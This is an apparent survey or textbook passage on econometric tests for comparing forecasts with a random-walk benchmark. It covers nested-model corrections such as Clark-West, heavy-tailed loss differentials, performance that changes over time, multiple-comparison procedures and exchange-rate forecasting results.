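$$\text{MSE-F} = P \times \frac{MSE_{benchmark} - MSE_{model}}{MSE_{model}}$$

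In the example it is 10 × 0.071/0.133 = 5.3. The critical values depend on the ratio P/R, the number of extra coefficients and the type of window, and tables exist only for one-step forecasts whose errors have constant variance. In other cases Clark and McCracken simulate the critical values with a bootstrap, which for one-step forecasts against a driftless random walk works as follows:

1. Estimate the larger model on the whole sample and keep its residuals.
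2. Multiply each residual by a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and treat the results as the changes in an artificial series. The random walk is true for this series by construction.
3. Repeat the whole forecasting exercise on the artificial series, keeping the actual values of the predictors, and compute the statistic.
4. Do this many times and reject at the 5% level if the actual statistic exceeds 95% of the simulated ones.

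### The Clark-West adjustment

Clark and West proposed a simpler correction. Since estimation noise lowers the expected differential by the average of $g^2$, they add $g^2$ back at each date:

$$d^{*} = e^2 - \left[(e-g)^2 - g^2\right] = 2eg$$

The researcher then runs a one-sided t-test on the mean of $d^*$, using an ordinary standard error for one-step forecasts and one that allows for autocorrelation at longer horizons.

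| Date | Forecast gap (g) | Differential | Squared gap | Adjusted differential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 6 | −0.1 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 7 | −0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.1 | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
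| 10 | −0.1 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.071 | 0.029 | 0.100 |

The adjustment raises the mean differential from 0.071 to 0.100. The same variance formula gives a standard error of 0.0401, and the statistic rises from 1.98 to 2.49.

The test uses normal critical values, 1.282 at the 10% level and 1.645 at the 5% level, although Clark and West could not prove that they are exact. In nearly all of the 400 tabulated distributions they checked, using 1.282 gives a true rejection rate between 5% and 10%. The median rejection rate in their 48 simulated settings was 8.0%. The case for these values is stronger when the benchmark is a driftless random walk, because it has no estimated coefficients. The expected value of 2eg is then exactly zero when the random walk is true, and with a rolling window the statistic is normal in large samples.

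The adjustment also recovers some of the lost power. In a simulation of stock returns, the larger model cut the true mean squared error by about 5%. With 360 forecasts and an estimation window of 120, the unadjusted test detected this gain 3.1% of the time and the adjusted test 19.0%. A bootstrap of the adjusted statistic detected it 27.0% of the time, but Clark and West had given the bootstrap the correct form of the process, which a researcher would not know.

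A significant Clark-West statistic does not mean that the model forecast better than the random walk. Suppose that a second model in the example forecasts 4 minus the previous value, which is the same distance from 2.0 on the other side. At every date, its forecast differs from the random walk's by four times as much as the original model's does. This multiplies both the mean of $d^*$ and its standard error by four, so the Clark-West statistic is still 2.49. Yet the second model's squared errors sum to 2.68, against 2.04 for the random walk, and its RMSE is 15% higher.

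The reason becomes clear if a forecaster combines the two methods, starting from the random walk's forecast and moving a fraction w of the way towards the model's. The value of w that minimises the sum of squared errors is

$$w = \frac{\sum eg}{\sum g^2}$$

The Clark-West statistic is positive whenever w is above zero, but the model has a lower RMSE than the random walk only if w is above one half. For the rival, w is 0.43. A significant statistic is therefore evidence that the model contains information the random walk lacks, and that a forecast between the two would probably do better than the random walk, but it does not support replacing the random walk with the model.

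Clark and West's application to US output growth has the same pattern. With rolling windows, an autoregression that included an index of economic activity had a mean squared error of 3.93, against 3.89 for the autoregression alone, and the adjusted statistic was 2.07. For monthly stock returns, adding the dividend-price ratio raised the mean squared error from 18.92 to 19.57, and the adjusted statistic was 0.04. A star beside an RMSE ratio above 1 in a published table usually comes from a test of this kind.

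The adjustment also relies on the algebra of squares, so it does not apply to log scores. Data revisions can invalidate these tests too. Clark and McCracken report that if revisions correct measurement error in the first releases, the standard statistics for nested models grow without limit even when the null hypothesis is true, and that a modified version avoids the problem.

Newer tests are designed to have statistics with provably normal distributions. *A Novel Approach to Predictive Accuracy Testing in Nested Environments* (2020) constructs one such set of statistics. *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions with an Application to the novel EA-MD-QD* (2025) extends related tests that average the two models' losses over partly different stretches of the evaluation sample, which keeps the variance from vanishing.

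### Testing the forecasts as made

Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White started from the other hypothesis in 2006. They keep the estimation window at a fixed length while the evaluation sample grows, so estimation error never disappears, the two forecasts never converge, and the variance of the differentials stays positive. The ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic, with a suitable long-run variance, is therefore normal in large samples even for nested models. The result covers most loss functions and estimation methods, but not expanding windows, in which estimation error does disappear. The Amisano-Giacomini test for log scores relies on this result.

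For expanding windows, Clark and McCracken (2009), in *Nested Forecast Model Comparisons*, treat the extra coefficients as small but not zero. With a rolling window, one extra predictor x and one-step errors of constant variance, the two models forecast equally well when the coefficient β on x satisfies

$$\beta^2\,\text{Var}(x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{R}$$

where Var(x) is the part of the predictor's variance that the other predictors do not explain. This is the same balance that decides whether a drift is worth estimating. For an expanding window, whose estimates improve over time, the right-hand side is smaller by the factor ln(1 + P/R)/(P/R), or 0.69 when P equals R. Their second bootstrap generates artificial data from a model with a coefficient of this size instead of zero, and so raises the critical value.

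The table gives results from Clark and McCracken's simulations of inflation forecasts with one extra predictor and a rolling window of 100 observations. Each cell is the percentage of samples in which a one-sided 10% test using the ordinary Diebold-Mariano statistic favoured the larger model.

| True situation | Forecasts (P) | Bootstrap with zero coefficient | Bootstrap with small coefficient | Normal critical value |
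|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra coefficient is zero | 100 | 10.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Extra coefficient is zero | 300 | 10.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Forecasts equally accurate | 100 | 28.7 | 10.0 | 6.3 |
| Forecasts equally accurate | 300 | 49.0 | 11.2 | 4.6 |

Each bootstrap rejects at about the intended rate when its own null hypothesis is true. When the forecasts are equally accurate, the bootstrap that imposes a zero coefficient rejects 49% of the time. Those rejections are correct because the extra coefficient is not zero, but they are not evidence of better forecasts.

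Giacomini and White's theory implies that the normal critical value's rejection rate in the last two rows should approach 10% as the number of forecasts grows, but it falls instead. With 1,000 and 2,000 forecasts, Clark and McCracken still found rates of only 4.8% and 5.2%. In these samples, the normal approximation is therefore unlikely to produce false claims for the larger model, but it has less power. When the larger model did forecast better, with 300 forecasts, the normal approximation rejected 67% of the time, compared with 98% for the zero-coefficient bootstrap.

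### Fixed windows and the diverging statistic

Giacomini and White stated that their result also holds for a fixed window, in which the researcher estimates the model only once. *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2020) gives a counterexample, and *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability* (McCracken, 2019) sets out the details.

In terms of a price, the benchmark is a random walk without drift and the rival is a random walk with drift. The rival estimates the drift as the average change $\bar{y}$ over the first R observations and uses that number at every later date. If the true drift is $\mu$ and the shocks have variance $\sigma^2$, the two are equally accurate on average when $\mu = \sigma/\sqrt{R}$. But once the researcher has estimated the drift, the expected differential at every later date is

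$$\bar{y}\,(2\mu - \bar{y})$$

This is zero only if the estimate is exactly 0 or $2\mu$. Suppose that $\sigma = 1$ and R = 25, so the true drift is 0.2, and that the estimate is 0.3. The expected differential is then 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.6, and the expected statistic is $0.05\sqrt{P}$, which is 0.5 after 100 forecasts and 5 after 10,000. With an estimate of 0.5, the expected statistics would be −0.5 and −5. Averaged over all possible estimation samples, the differential is zero, but the researcher has only one, and a long enough evaluation sample always leads to rejection.

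The differentials in this example are covariance stationary, which Diebold regards as sufficient for the test. But because they all share one estimation error, their autocovariance is the same at every lag, so they lack the short memory that Diebold and Lopez had listed as a separate condition.

The test is still useful for fixed windows despite the counterexample. Given the estimated drift of 0.3, the rival is more accurate than the benchmark, and the test correctly detects this. Someone who wants to know whether a large neural network they have trained beats the random walk can take its coefficients as given and run the ordinary test. A rejection applies to that network and does not show that the same method, trained on another sample, would also beat the random walk.

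With a rolling window, old estimation errors drop out as new data come in, so the autocorrelation in the loss differential ends after R − 1 lags and the test statistic is approximately normal in large samples. In McCracken's simulations, a 5% test of one-step forecasts rejected a true null 3 to 7% of the time, except with only 25 forecasts, when the rate reached 9%. At longer horizons it reached 20%. Even one-step differentials can be autocorrelated with rolling windows, which is another reason to use a wide bandwidth with fixed-b critical values.

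### The objection to equal accuracy at every date

Giacomini and White's paper also contains a stricter, conditional hypothesis, that the expected differential is zero at every date given everything known at the forecast origin. Zhu and Timmermann (2020), in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, examined when this can be true. If $f_b$ and $f_m$ are the benchmark's and the model's forecasts, the expected squared-error differential at origin t is

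$$(f_m - f_b)\left(2E_t[y_{t+1}] - f_b - f_m\right)$$

Unless the forecasts are identical, the expected difference in their squared errors is zero only if the expected outcome lies exactly halfway between them. Both forecasts contain estimation errors, so the expected outcome would have to move with those errors. In the working paper *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, McCracken (2020) constructs a process for which the hypothesis holds, but he considers such cases very unlikely in economic data. He gives the example of three banks that forecast inflation. If the first bank's forecasts are as accurate as the second's and the third's at every date, then the second and third banks must always issue the same forecast.

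The hypothesis is almost certainly false, and the test is of little use for measuring how false it is in small samples. McCracken found that the test's power was mostly below 25% unless there were 1,000 forecasts. In the first version of their paper, Zhu and Timmermann concluded that the hypothesis "cannot be valid" with rolling windows. In the revised version, they say that it fails in many situations, but that this objection does not apply to the weaker hypothesis of equal accuracy on average, which most researchers test.

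The choice of hypothesis affects the standard error. Under the conditional hypothesis, one-step differentials are uncorrelated, so Giacomini and White's one-step formula omits the autocovariances. Under the weaker hypothesis, the differentials may be correlated, and the formula is no longer valid. Zhu and Timmermann simulated heavily skewed shocks with a ten-observation window and 1,000 forecasts, and a 5% test without autocovariances rejected a true null 19% of the time. Adding a few autocovariances lowered this to 13%. A t-test on the average differentials from the two halves of the evaluation sample rejected 5% of the time, but with only two averages its critical value is 12.7, so it can detect only very consistent gains. Using more blocks, such as the five in Shin and Schor's comparison, is a reasonable compromise.

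### Diebold's case for full-sample comparisons

Diebold considers much of this literature misdirected. In his words, "DM is a test for comparing forecasts, not models." It suits surveys, market prices and proprietary forecasts, for which the researcher has only the errors. A researcher who knows the models and wants to choose between them has better tools, he argues, because splitting the sample throws information away. For two nested linear regressions with normal errors, the F-test on the full sample is the most powerful test. A Bayesian would compare marginal likelihoods, which also use all the data. For many models he recommends information criteria, which add a penalty for each of the k estimated coefficients to the fit, measured by the maximised likelihood L over T observations:

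$$AIC = 2k - 2\ln L \qquad\qquad SIC = k\ln T - 2\ln L$$

AIC and SIC both select the model with the lowest value. In the ten-date example, the least-squares autoregression has a sum of squared errors of 1.12, against 2.04 for the random walk. Its AIC is lower by about 2 and its SIC by a little over 1, so both narrowly favour it. The F-statistic for c = b = 0 is 3.25, with a p-value of 0.09 from the usual tables. Those tables are wrong here because the predictor has a unit root if the random walk is true. David Dickey and Wayne Fuller's tables for this case put the 10% cutoff above 4, so the full-sample test does not reject the random walk. Comparing a model with a random walk therefore requires special critical values in the full sample as well.

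In a reply titled *Comment*, Hansen and Timmermann (2015) defend out-of-sample tests as a protection against data mining. Adding k useless predictors to a regression lowers the sum of squared errors in the estimation sample by k times the shock variance on average, and raises it by the same amount in a fresh sample of the same size and design. A large model therefore has an advantage in an in-sample test and a disadvantage in an out-of-sample test. They simulated a researcher who searches over all regressions with four predictors from a pool of useless ones. In the estimation sample, a single regression has a 5% chance of beating the benchmark by a set margin. Out of sample, the researcher has to try all 4,845 regressions from a pool of 20 predictors to have the same 5% chance.

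That protection comes from the handicap, so it weakens if the researcher compensates the larger model for its estimation noise, as the Clark-West adjustment does. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge this. They also agree with Diebold that out-of-sample tests have little power to show that a coefficient is not zero. They found that trying different sample splits can more than quadruple a 5% rejection rate. They recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results, since good out-of-sample accuracy is more likely to be spurious if the model fits poorly in the estimation sample.

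The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Diebold accepts out-of-sample comparisons for learning when and why a model forecast well, if the researcher uses the data available at the time. His argument for using the full sample is persuasive for testing whether a coefficient is zero. It is weaker when the relationship may have changed, or when the method is a large machine-learning system with no usable likelihood or count of coefficients.

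### Models that may overlap

Two models can coincide even when neither is a special case of the other. Suppose one predicts changes in inflation from unemployment and the other from oil prices. If neither predictor helps, both models reduce to the same random walk, and the variance of the differentials vanishes as it does for nested models. If at least one predictor helps, the usual test may be valid. The researcher does not know which case applies, and earlier advice was to test whether the models coincide first or accept a conservative test.

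Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, avoid the preliminary test by adding random noise to the statistic:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\sum d_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{P}}\sum z_t}{\sqrt{\widehat{LRV} + \eta^2\,\frac{1}{P}\sum z_t^2}}$$

The $z_t$ are simulated standard normal draws, and $\eta$ is a small number, chosen from the data, that shrinks as the sample grows. If the models differ, the differentials dominate and the statistic is close to the ordinary one. If the models coincide, the noise dominates and the statistic is approximately standard normal. Normal critical values are therefore valid in both cases, for fixed and expanding windows and for many loss functions. Corradi and colleagues found that factors extracted from a large set of economic series improved forecasts of US bond returns.

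The result depends partly on the random draws, so two researchers with the same data can get different p-values, which is a reason to report the seed. The noise also doesn't offset the disadvantage that estimation error gives the estimated model. When the benchmark is the random walk, the nesting is known in advance, so the Clark-West test is probably the better choice.

### Choosing a test

The table matches each hypothesis to a test. It assumes squared-error loss except where it mentions log scores.

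| Question | Estimation window | Test | Critical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these particular forecasts equally accurate? | None, unknown, or fixed with the coefficients taken as given | Diebold-Mariano | Fixed-b or fixed-m |
| Are two non-nested models equally accurate at their true coefficients? | Any | Diebold-Mariano, with West's variance if the estimation method does not minimise squared error | Normal |
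| Does the model contain information that the random walk lacks? | Rolling or expanding | Clark-West, one-sided | 1.645 at 5%, or a bootstrap |
| Are the forecasts equally accurate on average, estimation error included? | Rolling, short relative to P | Diebold-Mariano with a long-run variance, following Giacomini and White | Fixed-b |
| Are the forecasts equally accurate on average, estimation error included? | Expanding, or rolling and long relative to P | Diebold-Mariano | Clark and McCracken's bootstrap with a small coefficient |
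| Do density forecasts from estimated models have equal log scores? | Rolling | Amisano-Giacomini | Fixed-b |
| Are two models equally accurate if they may share their only useful predictors? | Fixed or expanding | Corradi and colleagues | Normal |

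## Outliers, changing performance and many comparisons

The tests described so far assume that the average loss differential is close to normally distributed, that a single average describes the whole evaluation sample, and that the researcher ran only one test. If any of these assumptions fails, even a well-chosen and correctly computed test can lead to the wrong conclusion.

### Loss differentials with infinite variance

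Extreme values of many financial series follow a power law, in which the probability of a value above $x$ is proportional to $x^{-\kappa}$, where κ is the tail index. With κ = 3, a value above $2x$ is one eighth as likely as a value above $x$. If κ is below 2, the variance is infinite and the normal approximation behind the Diebold-Mariano test fails.

Squaring an error halves its tail index, because $e^2$ exceeds $x$ whenever $|e|$ exceeds $\sqrt{x}$. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, cite a tail index estimate of 3 for stock returns. If forecast errors have that index, they have finite variance, but their squares have an index of 1.5 and infinite variance.

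The differential between two squared errors is often safer than this suggests. It equals $2eg - g^2$, where g is the gap between the forecasts, so it keeps the error's own tail index as long as the gap stays moderate. Log scores from normal densities lack that protection. If the two densities have the same centre but different standard deviations, the differential is

$$d = \log\frac{\sigma_b}{\sigma_m} + \frac{e^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_b^2} - \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}\right)$$

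where b stands for the benchmark and m for the model. The squared error remains, and every extreme outcome favours the wider density.

The distortion in the test comes from this one-sidedness. Frederiksen and colleagues simulated differentials with a true mean of zero and moderate autocorrelation. When extremes were equally likely on both sides, a 5% Diebold-Mariano test rejected between 3% and 8% of the time. The table gives the rejection rates when 90% of the extremes were positive.

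| Tail index | Diebold-Mariano, 1,000 forecasts | Diebold-Mariano, 100,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 1,000 forecasts | Subsampling, 100,000 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

Most samples don't contain the few enormous positive values that bring the true mean up to zero, so their average and estimated variance are both too low. Longer samples barely help, because the extreme values they still lack are even larger.

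Subsampling, the remedy in the last two columns, takes its critical values from the data instead of the normal distribution:

1. Divide the sum of the P differentials by the square root of the sum of their squares.
2. Compute the same ratio for every run of $1.5\sqrt{P}$ consecutive dates, rounded down.
3. Reject equal accuracy at the 5% level if the full-sample ratio lies outside the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the short-run ratios.

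The procedure needs no estimate of the tail index or the long-run variance, but it needs a long sample. In the ten-date example, the seven runs of four dates have ratios from 0.40 to 1.42. The full-sample ratio is 1.68, so the procedure rejects, but seven overlapping runs give almost no information about a 2.5% tail.

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to 6,333 daily value-at-risk forecasts for the won-dollar exchange rate. Value at risk here is the return that the currency should fall below on 5% of days. In the Diebold-Mariano test, one volatility model significantly beat all nine competitors, with a statistic of 3.76 against a simple 500-day rolling window. The subsampling test did not reject equal accuracy for that pair, because its ratio of 5.23 lay between the critical values of −2.09 and 6.29. It also did not reject equal accuracy against the 125-day and 250-day windows.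 The loss differentials for the 500-day window had a tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest in absolute value were positive.

A researcher can check for the problem by estimating the tail index from the largest absolute differentials. The Hill estimator takes the k largest, averages the logarithms of their ratios to the (k+1)th largest, and takes the reciprocal of that average. An estimate that stays below 2 over a range of k suggests that the variance is infinite. Quarterly samples are too short for this estimate, but a plot will show whether the extremes all fall on one side of zero. Scoring fat-tailed densities, or using absolute error or the CRPS, reduces the problem by making the differentials less extreme.

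Volatility measured from squared returns may have a tail index of 1.5, which gives its squared forecast errors an index of 0.75 and therefore an infinite mean. There is then no finite expected loss for any test to compare, and the Diebold-Mariano test rejects less than 5% of the time however long the sample. Absolute error still has a finite mean in that case.

### When the events that matter are scarce

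One-sided extremes also cause trouble when every variance is finite. Forecasters often issue intervals that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 99%. The interval score is a loss equal to the interval's width plus, when the outcome falls outside, a penalty of 2/α times its distance from the interval, where α is the permitted miss rate. For a 99% interval, α is 0.01, so each unit of distance adds 200 to the score.

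If the outcome falls inside both intervals, their scores differ only by the difference in their widths, which is known in advance. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, concludes that the effective sample size is the number of misses, not the number of forecasts. Accurate 95% intervals produce about four misses in eighty quarters. The censored likelihood has the same limitation, because its score is also fixed when the forecast is made if the outcome is outside the tail.

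Coelho's simulations set the widths so that a narrow and a wide interval had the same expected score. For normal outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and 99% intervals, the two intervals are roughly ±2.19 and ±3.15. The narrow interval scores better by 1.9 on every date without a miss, and each miss adds a penalty of about 67 on average. Over 250 dates it should miss about seven times, and the gains and penalties cancel. If a sample has only four misses of average size, the narrow interval finishes more than 200 points ahead, and the estimated variance is small because most of the differentials are identical.

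In those samples of 250, a two-sided 5% Diebold-Mariano test should have favoured the narrow interval 2.5% of the time. It did so 12.0% of the time with normal outcomes and 18.6% with fat-tailed ones. It favoured the wide interval at most 2.8% of the time in every setting. In every setting with fewer than 25 expected misses, the test favoured the narrow interval more than 5% of the time. With fat tails, it also did so in one setting with 63 expected misses.

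The small-sample corrections described earlier do not help, because they adjust the variance estimate and the problem is skewness. The Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold and fixed-m versions changed the error rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. A bootstrap-t test largely fixed the problem. The test resamples the dates, in blocks if the differentials are dependent, recomputes the statistic around the original mean each time, and uses percentiles of the results as critical values. Its error rate in favour of the narrow interval was at most 3.6%, except in the smallest fat-tailed design, where it was 6.4%.

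Coelho also compared six models of daily losses on seven stock indices, using forecasts of value at risk and of expected shortfall, the average loss on days when losses exceed the value at risk. In 250-day windows at the 97.5% level, 73% of significant Diebold-Mariano results favoured the model that forecast smaller losses. Of these, 18.4% contradicted the two models' ranking on all the other days, compared with 6.9% of the results that favoured the more cautious model. The 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, but the direction agrees with the simulations.

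A table comparing extreme forecasts should therefore report the number of misses beside the p-value. If there are fewer than about 25, a significant result for the narrower interval deserves little weight. Coelho also offers a stricter tool, a confidence sequence, which is an interval for the average score difference that remains valid however often the researcher checks it. It needed two to three times as many forecasts as the Diebold-Mariano test to reach the same power. It is probably worth using when a regulator's decision depends on the answer, but that many forecasts are hard to obtain with quarterly data.

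### Performance that changes over time

Suppose that a model's expected differential against the random walk is +0.15 in each of 40 quarters and −0.15 in each of the next 40, with a standard deviation of 0.3 around those values. The expected differential averages zero over the 80 quarters, so a Diebold-Mariano test on all of them has almost no chance of finding a difference. On the first 40 quarters alone, the expected statistic would be 3.2.

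The cumulative plot described earlier for squared errors makes this easy to see, since here it would climb to about 6 and return to zero. The same plot works for log scores. In the ten-date example, the running total rises unevenly to 2.12, and the surprise at date 11 drops it to about −14.7. However, a sum of unpredictable differentials is close to a random walk, so the running total can climb for a long time by chance even when the two methods are equally accurate.

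Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi proposed the fluctuation test in 2010 to separate drift from real change. The researcher averages the differentials over a rolling window of m dates, turns each average into a Diebold-Mariano statistic, and takes the largest in absolute value:

$$\max_j \frac{\sqrt{m}\,|\bar d_j|}{\sqrt{\widehat{LRV}}}$$

Here $\bar d_j$ is the average over the window ending at date j, and the long-run variance comes from the full sample. The largest of many averages is often far from zero by chance, so the critical value must exceed 1.96. It is about 3.0 at the 5% level for a window covering 30% of the evaluation sample. Plotting the rolling averages between two horizontal lines at the critical value shows whether and when the model was better. If the window is much longer than the period when the model was better, it dilutes the gain and the test can miss it.

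*A robust test for equal predictive accuracy* (Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga, 2026) uses the same maximum, but with a different formula for the critical value and a window whose share of the evaluation sample shrinks as the sample grows. The main benefit is robustness to estimation noise in the forecasts, so a researcher doesn't need to know the forecasters' models, estimation methods or sample sizes, which institutions rarely disclose. This works because a short window contains too few dates for small errors in the coefficients to matter beside the ordinary noise in the differentials.

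Their basic version is not robust to changing volatility. A second version rescales the differentials by an estimate of the local variance before averaging, which makes it robust if the volatility changes slowly or in occasional jumps. Both versions still require limits on the tails and on dependence over time, so neither handles infinite variance.

The new test is also not fully robust in realistic samples. One simulated design used an estimation method whose noise does not cancel out of the test. With 100 observations for estimation and 100 forecasts, a 5% Diebold-Mariano test rejected a true null 35% of the time and the new test 9%. With 50 observations for estimation and 300 forecasts, the rates were 45% and 19%. In another design, the variance jumped late in the sample. With 400 forecasts, a short-window fluctuation test without rescaling rejected a true null 74% of the time, compared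 with 5% for the rescaled version of the new test. With 50 forecasts, the rescaled version rejected 13% of the time.

The null hypothesis is equal accuracy at every date at the true coefficients, so a rejection does not establish that forecasts made with estimated coefficients will be better. As in other tests of this hypothesis, the variance of the loss difference is also zero if the random walk is true and the rival model nests it. The test is therefore better suited to comparing the random walk with surveys and other non-nested forecasts than with an autoregression.

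The new test finds reversals in relative performance that an average can miss. In a design with 400 forecasts where each method was better for part of the sample, it rejected 21 to 36% of the time, against 3 to 5% for the Diebold-Mariano test. On the Survey of Professional Forecasters, Demetrescu and colleagues found that the survey's gains over no-change and autoregressive forecasts came mainly in recessions. A user still has to judge whether the next recession will resemble the earlier ones, because no test on past data can show this.

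### Twenty tests at the 5% level

A paper that compares five models with the random walk at four horizons contains 20 tests. If every null hypothesis is true and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one rejection at the 5% level is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

Forecasts of related series share shocks, so the tests are rarely independent. The probability of at least one false rejection is therefore usually lower than for independent tests, but it stays well above 5% unless the tests are nearly identical. The problem is worse in large studies. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, 2026) compares 17 methods on 50 assets at three horizons. Testing one method against the other 16 for every asset and horizon would take 2,400 tests. If all the methods were equally accurate, 120 of these would reject at the 5% level on average.

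The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It is valid however the tests depend on one another, but it loses power when they are closely related. With many p-values, a histogram also helps, because the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 if every null is true. In the survey application by Demetrescu and colleagues, p-values for housing starts were spread fairly evenly, as chance alone would produce, while those for inflation, unemployment and output were concentrated near zero on the tests designed for changing performance.

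Halbert White's reality check, published in 2000, asks whether *any* model on a list beats the benchmark. If $d_{j,t}$ is the benchmark's loss minus model j's, the null hypothesis is that $E(d_j) \le 0$ for every model. The test statistic is the largest value of $\sqrt{P}\,\bar d_j$, and a bootstrap supplies its distribution:

1. Draw blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until the artificial sample has P dates. Keep all the models' differentials for a date together, which preserves the correlation between models.
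2. Compute each model's average differential in the artificial sample and subtract its average in the real one, so that no model has a true advantage.
3. Record the largest result, multiplied by $\sqrt{P}$.
4. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of recorded values at least as large as the actual statistic.

Peter Hansen's superior predictive ability test of 2005 makes two changes to White's test. It divides each average by its own standard error, so that a model with erratic losses does not dominate the maximum. It also changes the second step, where White's test treats models that did much worse than the benchmark as if they were exactly as good, so a researcher can hide a good model by adding many bad ones. Hansen's test keeps the bad models' poor averages, so they rarely supply the maximum.

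The ten-date example shows the effect of the first change. The table adds two forecasts from earlier sections, a constant forecast of 2.0 and one equal to 4 minus the previous value.

| Forecast | Mean squared-error differential | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.071 | 0.036 | 1.98 |
| Constant 2.0 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 1.27 |
| 4 minus previous value | −0.064 | 0.132 | −0.48 |

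White's statistic comes from the constant, which has the largest average gain, and Hansen's comes from the model, whose gain is steadier. The model's one-sided p-value is 0.024, or 0.072 after a Bonferroni correction for three forecasts.

Both tests work the same way with log-score differentials, although one surprising outcome can dominate every model's average. Hansen's test assumes finite variance, and Frederiksen and colleagues propose a version with subsampled critical values for cases where the variance is infinite. Estimation noise also lowers the averages of models that nest the random walk, which makes both tests conservative for these models.

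Often no method is a natural benchmark. The model confidence set, which Hansen, Asger Lunde and James Nason published in 2011, starts with all the methods and tests whether they have equal expected loss. If the test rejects, the researcher removes the method with the worst standardized loss and repeats the test until it no longer rejects. In large samples, the remaining set contains the best method with at least the chosen probability, for example 95%. The procedure works with both squared errors and log scores.

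The confidence set is interpreted like a confidence interval. Uninformative data leave a large set, and a method's inclusion means only that the data have not ruled it out as the best. If the set includes the random walk, a claim that some rival beats it needs other evidence. In Brini's comparison, the most accurate foundation model (a neural network trained in advance on many other series) had an average loss 1.6% below that of a standard volatility regression at the one-day horizon. The confidence set included this model for every asset, but for most assets it also included the regression and several other methods.

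None of these procedures corrects for models that a researcher tried but left out of the comparison. Computing a separate confidence set for each series also does not correct for the number of series. With 50 assets and three horizons, 150 sets at 95% coverage could omit the best method seven or eight times. A researcher making one overall claim can avoid this by averaging the scaled loss differentials across series at each date and running one test on the averages.

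### The case against requiring significance

All these corrections make it harder for a new method to displace the random walk, and some researchers think it is already too hard. In *On the usefulness of the Diebold-Mariano test* (2011), Costantini and Kunst object to the common practice of keeping the simple benchmark unless a rival is significantly better. They argue that exactly equal accuracy is implausible because reality is more complex than either model, and that choosing the method with the lower out-of-sample error already penalizes complexity because estimation noise raises the larger model's error.

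That penalty is comparable to the one in AIC. For one extra coefficient, AIC prefers the larger model when twice the gain in log-likelihood exceeds 2. Costantini and Kunst (2018) point out in *On using predictive-ability tests in the selection of time-series prediction models* that this happens by chance almost 16% of the time. Adding an independent 5% test would reduce this to under 1%. The two criteria are not independent, however. A significantly better model always has the lower error, so requiring both amounts to requiring significance. But for nested models the ordinary test rejects far less often than its nominal level, so in practice it may be just as severe as adding an independent test.

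Their simulations support the objection only in part. In the 2011 paper, a forecaster chose between two models based on their past errors and then forecast the next value. With nested models, requiring a significant difference between the models raised the forecast error for almost all parameter values, except when the simple model was true. With non-nested models and 100 observations, it improved forecasts in 34 of 48 designs, mostly because the default model was usually the better one. With 200 observations, it improved them in 25. It made no consistent difference on data from a nonlinear process. In the journal version of the later paper, Costantini and Kunst (2021) found some gains from testing in small samples, but most of the evidence was against it.

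Kunst (2003), in *Testing for Relative Predictive Accuracy*, attributes the dispute to a confusion of aims. A forecaster has to issue a forecast either way, and using the more complex model usually takes little extra effort. Suppose that model has a Diebold-Mariano statistic of 1.0 against the random walk, and the forecaster had no prior reason to favour either. The p-value is 0.32, yet the model has about an 84% probability of being more accurate, so using it is sensible. But when a researcher announces that a method beats the random walk, others will build on the claim, and journals mostly receive successful results. It is therefore reasonable to require significance for such a claim, corrected for the number of attempts.

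Choosing the model with the best past record is riskier when there are many candidates. If 20 equally useless models have independent Diebold-Mariano statistics, the highest will average about 1.9, so the best model's past lead is mostly luck. Averaging the leading forecasts avoids relying on a single model. In Brini's comparison, the equal-weight average of the best foundation model and the standard regression matched the best single method, and it was in the model confidence set for at least 98% of assets at every horizon.

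## What comparisons with the random walk have found

Researchers have rarely forecast exchange rates or share prices more accurately than a random walk. They have done better with output growth, which returns to a mean, and their success with inflation has varied by period. Several papers from 2026 report larger gains, some from neural networks trained in advance on other series. Some of these gains pass the checks in earlier sections, but others probably come from a wrong sign, inconsistent benchmarks or data that the forecaster could not have had when making the forecast.

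### Exchange rates

Economists spent three decades trying to overturn Meese and Rogoff's 1983 result. Barbara Rossi reviewed their work in 2013 and concluded that predictability depends on the predictor, the horizon, the sample period, the model and the evaluation method. Linear models with few coefficients to estimate did best. The most useful predictors were a country's net foreign assets and the inflation and output figures that central banks respond to when they set interest rates. The driftless random walk was the hardest benchmark to beat.

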